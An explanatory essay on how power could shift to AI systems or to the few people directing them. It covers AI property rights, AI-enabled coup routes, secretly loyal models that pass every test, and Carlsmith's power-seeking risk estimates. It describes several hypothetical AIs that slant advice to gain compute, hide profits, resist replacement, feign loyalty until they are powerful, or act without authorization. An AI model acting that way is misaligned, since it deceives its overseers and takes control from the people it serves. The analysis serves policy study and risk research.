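One objection to letting AIs own property is that an AI could get rich and use its wealth to buy computing power, weapons or political influence. It would also keep any wealth that human owners lose to it.

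Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference for most kinds of AI. Weak systems couldn't threaten people even with money, and extremely powerful ones could defeat people with or without rights. Rights matter for systems in between, which are dangerous but still have something to lose in a war. In their model, such a system would almost certainly attack if it had no rights, so giving it rights can only postpone or prevent the war. They accept that the delay could make a later war worse if the AI used the time to become unbeatable.

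This reply depends on the assumption that war is otherwise almost certain. If Yang and Zhai are right that most AI agents will remain assets working for their owners, there may be no war to prevent, and property rights could turn people's tools into independent rivals. Someone who expects capable AI to have unwanted goals that nobody can remove has much more reason to accept the proposal than someone who expects developers to solve that problem.

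People could lose influence even if the rights keep the peace. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40 percent of the original resources from a war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

Now suppose the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning. It can expect 72 percent of the resources from a war (0.9 × 80), and people can expect 8 percent. Peace is still better for both, but only if people accept a share between 8 and 28 percent. Such a deal would prevent the war that Salib and Goldstein want to avoid, but AI would control most of the world's resources.

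People could improve their bargaining position by making war more destructive. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked, which would hurt AI far more than people. If a war destroyed 60 percent of all resources instead of 20, an AI with a 90 percent chance of winning could expect to gain only 36 percent of the original resources by fighting, and people could keep up to 64 percent in a peaceful division. Such a system would be dangerous, since a false alarm or a terrorist could set it off.

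Salib and Goldstein would also pair the rights with duties. The law could forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving themselves without human oversight, and take property or contracts away from those that broke these rules. They want the penalties to reflect how much closer an offense brings an AI to being uncontrollable, because the offense may do no harm at the time. Enforcement would be difficult, because a court would have to distinguish an AI that pays for ordinary advertising from one that is slowly changing how people vote, and it might need another AI to do so.

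*How to Count AIs* describes a middle course, the algorithmic corporation, which is run by AI but owned by people. The owners would keep the profits, but their influence would depend on whether they could still judge the AI that manages their property and replace it if necessary.

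## Whether power passes to AI or to the few people who direct it

An AI system that makes a ministry's decisions may be doing what the president wants, or it may be pursuing goals that nobody meant to give it. AI effectively holds the minister's position either way. Who decides and whose goals the decisions serve can combine in four ways:

| Who decides | The decisions serve a human principal | The decisions serve the AI's own goals |
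|---|---|---|
| A human | A finance minister reads an AI's forecasts and then writes the budget her voters asked for | A president chooses among options that his AI adviser has slanted to get more computing power for itself |
| An AI | An AI awards a ministry's contracts by rules that the prime minister wrote | An AI runs a company and secretly moves its profits to servers that only the AI controls |

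An AI has goals of its own, in this sense, if it consistently works toward results that no principal asked for or would approve of. It doesn't need feelings or consciousness.

The AI share includes everything in the bottom row, whoever benefits, so the share can be high even if very few people rule. Suppose AI effectively holds 900 of a country's 1,000 influential positions. The AI share is then 90 percent, whoever the AIs work for. Many people still have a say if each AI works for a different owner, agency or group of voters, but one person rules if all 900 follow the president's orders.

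A formula economists use to measure market concentration shows the difference. It squares each principal's share of the positions, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total. If 1,000 principals have one position each, the result is 1,000. If the president directs 900 positions and 100 other people have one each, the result is about 1.2, close to one-person rule.

SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which both changes happen at once. Most office professionals spend much of 2028 managing AI agents, while power concentrates in the US president and a handful of technology executives. The scenario is part of a policy proposal, and the group does not present it as a prediction.

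### Fewer people to persuade

Large projects have always needed many people. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. The leaders of such projects have to convince these people that the work is at least acceptable. A leader with an AI workforce would not have to do this, and leaders with access to the best AI would gain the most from this change.

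Even without AI, a small part of an army can be enough to seize a government. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview with a researcher at Forethought, explains this using *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, and they want to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. The plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, the army starts to support them. A tenth of the army can defeat the other nine-tenths, because soldiers who oppose the coup can't safely find out how many others agree with them.

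Davidson applies the same reasoning to AI. If 10 percent of an army's AI systems were loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10 percent might be enough for the plot to succeed.

Keeping power usually takes much more cooperation than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it returned power to a more democratic government. The officers had the weapons but couldn't run the country without other people's cooperation. If AI could do the work of the officials, engineers and teachers who refused to cooperate, a similar government might never have to give up power.

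### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a few people, or even one person, take over a country.

The most direct way for a few people to gain power through AI is to give a leader AI systems that openly obey him. During a dangerous rivalry with another country, an army might rush to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state is often commander in chief, so he has a respectable reason to demand that the robots follow his orders. If the developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but nobody specifies what they should do when the two conflict, some of them might follow an illegal order.

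AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The chief executive of an AI company might replace most of his researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Years later, an army might buy robots that pass every safety test and still take the executive's side in a coup. Researchers have already trained models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but these early deceptions were basic and easy to discover.

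The third way is for a few people with exclusive access to the strongest AI to use it for planning, hacking and designing weapons. They could break into military systems or secretly build their own drones, without needing loyal AI in the army. Davidson and his co-authors expect access to narrow because training costs are rising and companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI does most of the research, a company may not need to give many employees access either.

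These routes can reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to an excellent AI strategist could ask it how to get obedient robots past parliament, and an executive with the best hacking tools could hide the evidence of a secret loyalty.

All three routes depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, when the paper came out. It would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. In the interview with Filan, Davidson expected the ability to persuade to come early, because training data contains many examples of people changing one another's minds. He thought long-range political strategy would probably take longer, because training gives a model little direct feedback on whether such plans work.

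### Would anyone get away with it?

Coups are very rare in mature democracies, although more than 200 succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Davidson and his co-authors attribute this rarity largely to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Robots would have whatever loyalties somebody gave them, so the historical record is less reassuring about an automated army than about a human one.

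Elected leaders have also taken over countries gradually, by filling courts and parliaments with supporters. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the 20th century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. A president who wanted to do the same with AI could work mostly in the open and claim that each step was legal.

An AI company's chief executive would have a harder time. He would start with better access to AI, but he would have to keep the AI's loyalty to him secret from employees, customers and auditors. If anyone kept a copy of the model, a test invented five years later could expose him. An army would also use hundreds of AI systems in different kinds of equipment, and a secret loyalty in the company's general model might not carry over to all of them. Military reviewers already look for foreign sabotage and could find the executive's tampering too.

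No weapons manufacturer seems to have used its weapons to seize its own country, and Davidson knew of no example. A company that tried would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and the army also buys weapons from other companies. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. Buying from several manufacturers would still help prevent a takeover, but much less if they all used the same company's AI to design their weapons.

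Another reason for hope is that opponents of a coup could use AI too. A parliament could use it to discover a plot, explain the plot to the public and identify a legal response. But parliament couldn't install its AI in robots that the president controls, and the AI's advice would have no legal force. This defense works best before the robots are in service.

Plotters might also fear their own AI. Filan suggested that a company head who was 95 percent sure of its loyalty would still face a 1-in-20 chance of handing power to an AI with different goals, which is a bad bet for someone with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company willing to sell a model despite such a risk might not think a secret loyalty made the risk much worse. But Davidson agreed that a plotter would have to put the AI in more powerful positions than he otherwise would, and that worry about misaligned AI could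 stop him.

80,000 Hours adds that AI may never become capable enough, or no developer may get far enough ahead of its competitors. People who already have power would also resist losing it if they could tell what was happening.

These objections are strongest against a takeover by a company, which would need a technical lead, a secret kept for years and control over many unfamiliar systems. They are weaker against a takeover by a head of state, who would not need secrecy. Davidson is especially worried about countries such as China and Russia, where the leader has already removed most of the checks on his power. AI there might mainly make an existing concentration of power permanent.

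### The people who write a model's character

An AI developer can influence thousands of offices without staging a coup or even planning to influence them. Many AI companies write a document, often called a model spec or constitution, that describes how a model should behave, and then train the model to follow it. If a company writes that its model should be cautious, the model will tend to give cautious advice to a mayor, a bank and a ministry of health.

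The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic in 2025 to help write this kind of document for Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he calls the work an unprecedented technical and philosophical challenge whose stakes rise as AI gains influence in society. He thinks the document's contents could matter for several dangers, including misuse by people who seek power. He also acknowledges the argument that most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from models that disobey the document, in which case improving its wording would do little.

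An AI agent's attitude to risk may look like a technical setting, but it can change what an office decides. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes two ways to set it. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude, while an off-the-shelf tool comes with an attitude that the developer has chosen or tightly limited.

Suppose a city can either take a guaranteed $3 million or flip a coin to gain $10 million or lose $1 million. The coin flip is worth $4.5 million on average, so a model that maximizes the average gain will recommend it, while a more cautious model will recommend the guaranteed $3 million. Both models have the same facts and the same goal of helping the city prosper. If the city uses an off-the-shelf model and officials usually follow its recommendations, the developer has largely decided how much risk the city takes.

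A proxy agent leaves this choice to the official, but it may copy a reckless official. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what an agent will do, which makes it hard to tell whether a limit is sensible caution or an attempt to steer the user.

80,000 Hours warns that models could subtly favor the companies that built them. A developer might train a model to do this, or it might happen by accident, for example if training rewards answers that keep customers subscribed. A ministry that asks such a model whether to regulate AI companies could then get advice biased toward the model's developer.

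Forethought's paper recommends that people always be able to read the spec of a model they deal with. That helps, but somebody still has to interpret the text when it is unclear. If a model follows what the spec's writers meant, they could have intended something that no other reader would guess. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use its rulings to take power. If it relies on its own reading, it may act on a loophole that everyone missed. The paper doesn't choose among these options but recommends testing models on a huge number of unlikely cases.

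Customers also limit a developer's influence. A minister can tell a model to take more risks, compare its answer with a competitor's, or switch suppliers. These limits are weak if she doesn't know that the default setting matters, and they disappear if every good model has the same default.

### When 40 percent use the same adviser

Suppose a parliament has 100 members, a bill needs 51 votes, and 40 members ask the same AI model about every bill. Without its advice, 20 of the 40 would vote yes and 20 would vote no. The model changes the vote of one in four members who disagree with it.

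If the model recommends a bill, 5 of the 20 opponents who use the model switch to yes. If it advises against the bill, 5 of the 20 supporters who use it switch to no. Since a bill needs 51 votes to pass, the model's advice decides any bill that would otherwise get 46 to 55 votes, even though 35 of the 40 members who use the model vote as they would have anyway.

Now suppose each of the 40 members uses a different model. The models are just as persuasive as before, but half recommend the bill and half oppose it. On average, two or three members switch in each direction, so the changes roughly cancel out. Each member still relies on AI as much, but no single model determines the result.

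Whether the shared advice amounts to power depends on who or what can choose its direction. If the developer can make the model support a bill by changing its instructions, the developer has power over every close vote, even if it never uses that power. If the model slants its advice toward a goal of its own, the AI has the power. But the model may instead be repeating to all 40 members a mistake it learned from its training data. Because nobody can use the mistake to get a particular result, its effect on laws is better described as influence than as power. That influence could become power if somebody noticed the mistake and learned how to trigger it.

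The members can also take this power away if they find out about it. Five votes are hard to notice on one bill, but a researcher could look for a pattern over several hundred bills, or randomly assign members to different models and compare their votes.

Shared advice is more powerful when people try to predict one another. In one Forethought scenario, most of an army's personnel rely on the same AI for strategic advice. A few senior officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. An officer who doubts this may still go along because he expects his colleagues to believe it. If he had heard the announcement from Singh's radio station, he could at least have asked a trusted adviser whether it was true, but in this scenario the adviser is also the source of the announcement.

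### Would AI seek power for itself?

An AI could seek power without valuing it for its own sake. More money and computing power would help it achieve nearly any goal, and it could achieve almost none if someone switched it off. An AI whose only goal is to raise a company's profits could therefore have a reason to prevent its own replacement.

Carlsmith turned this idea into a detailed argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He asked whether six things would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

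1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced abilities that makes plans and understands its own strategic situation (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause damage on the scale of $1 trillion or more (65 percent).
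5. This grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity (40 percent).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95 percent).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. The product of the first four is about 13.5 percent, so Carlsmith thought AI was more likely to make a damaging but limited attempt to gain power than to take over completely. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, notes that a year later he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

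The result ranged from about 1 percent with low estimates for the premises to about 40 percent with high ones. Carlsmith also restated the argument with three premises, in case dividing it into six had distorted his judgment, and again got about 5 percent. He considered this a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Like the disempowerment surveys, these figures don't measure AI's share of influential positions. AI could hold most of these positions and still faithfully serve the people who direct it, which would make the fourth premise false. Carlsmith also left out scenarios in which AI gives the wrong people power, so an AI-enabled coup by a president wouldn't count toward his 5 percent estimate.

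Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, also doubt that an AI seeking power would gain much of it. Organizations normally give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. An AI that tried to gain power in unintended ways would probably reveal this while handling minor decisions, and organizations would then not give it more important ones.

That reply works if an AI behaves the same way in small and large jobs. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), one condition for the danger is that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training. A system with that knowledge could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. But many copies would have to keep up the pretense in thousands of small jobs, and one careless copy could expose it.

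Other sceptics reject the idea that an AI would have one lasting goal. A system that translates a contract and then stops has little use for money or allies. This is a good reason to build AI from many limited tools where possible. The argument is less reassuring when applied to influential positions, because a central bank or a large company has to pursue aims over many years, and an AI that could run one would need to plan over the same period.

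People can also respond to smaller failures before AI takes over completely. Carlsmith's estimate for his fifth premise already allows for this, since it implies a 60 percent chance that even very damaging attempts stop short of disempowering everyone. The premise is less likely to hold if governments and companies react quickly, and more likely if competitors keep using the same AI after an accident.

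In 2026, AI agents from more than one company acted on outside computer systems without authorization. This shows that agents can go beyond what the people directing them allow, but breaking into a system once doesn't give them regular influence over many people. The agents would come closer to holding power if they could keep their access after the companies tried to stop them, and use it to control what others do.

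### A ruler who can't tell whether he is in charge

Someone who uses AI to seize power could also give the AI a chance to take it from him. He has to trust the AI with weapons and secrets, and he can't ask many people to watch it, because most of them would oppose the coup. If the AI only seemed loyal, it could let him win and remove him later.

In the comments on Forethought's LessWrong summary of the paper, one reader suggested that an AI that had seized a country and handed it to the person directing it had probably been loyal all along. Another doubted this, because a disloyal AI might still find the human leader useful. Foreign governments, for instance, might negotiate with a president but not with a machine, so the AI could leave the president in office for years while it gained control of more resources.

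The president would then belong in the right-hand column of the table, though he would believe he was in the left. He could partly test this by changing his mind and seeing whether the AI's actions changed too. But an AI trying to keep him cooperative would follow most of his orders, so the result would mean little unless he asked it to give up something it needed, such as its weapons or its control over its own updates. He would have to make that test while other people or independent systems could still help him if the AI refused, and a ruler who had used AI to get rid of everyone else would have no one left to help him.
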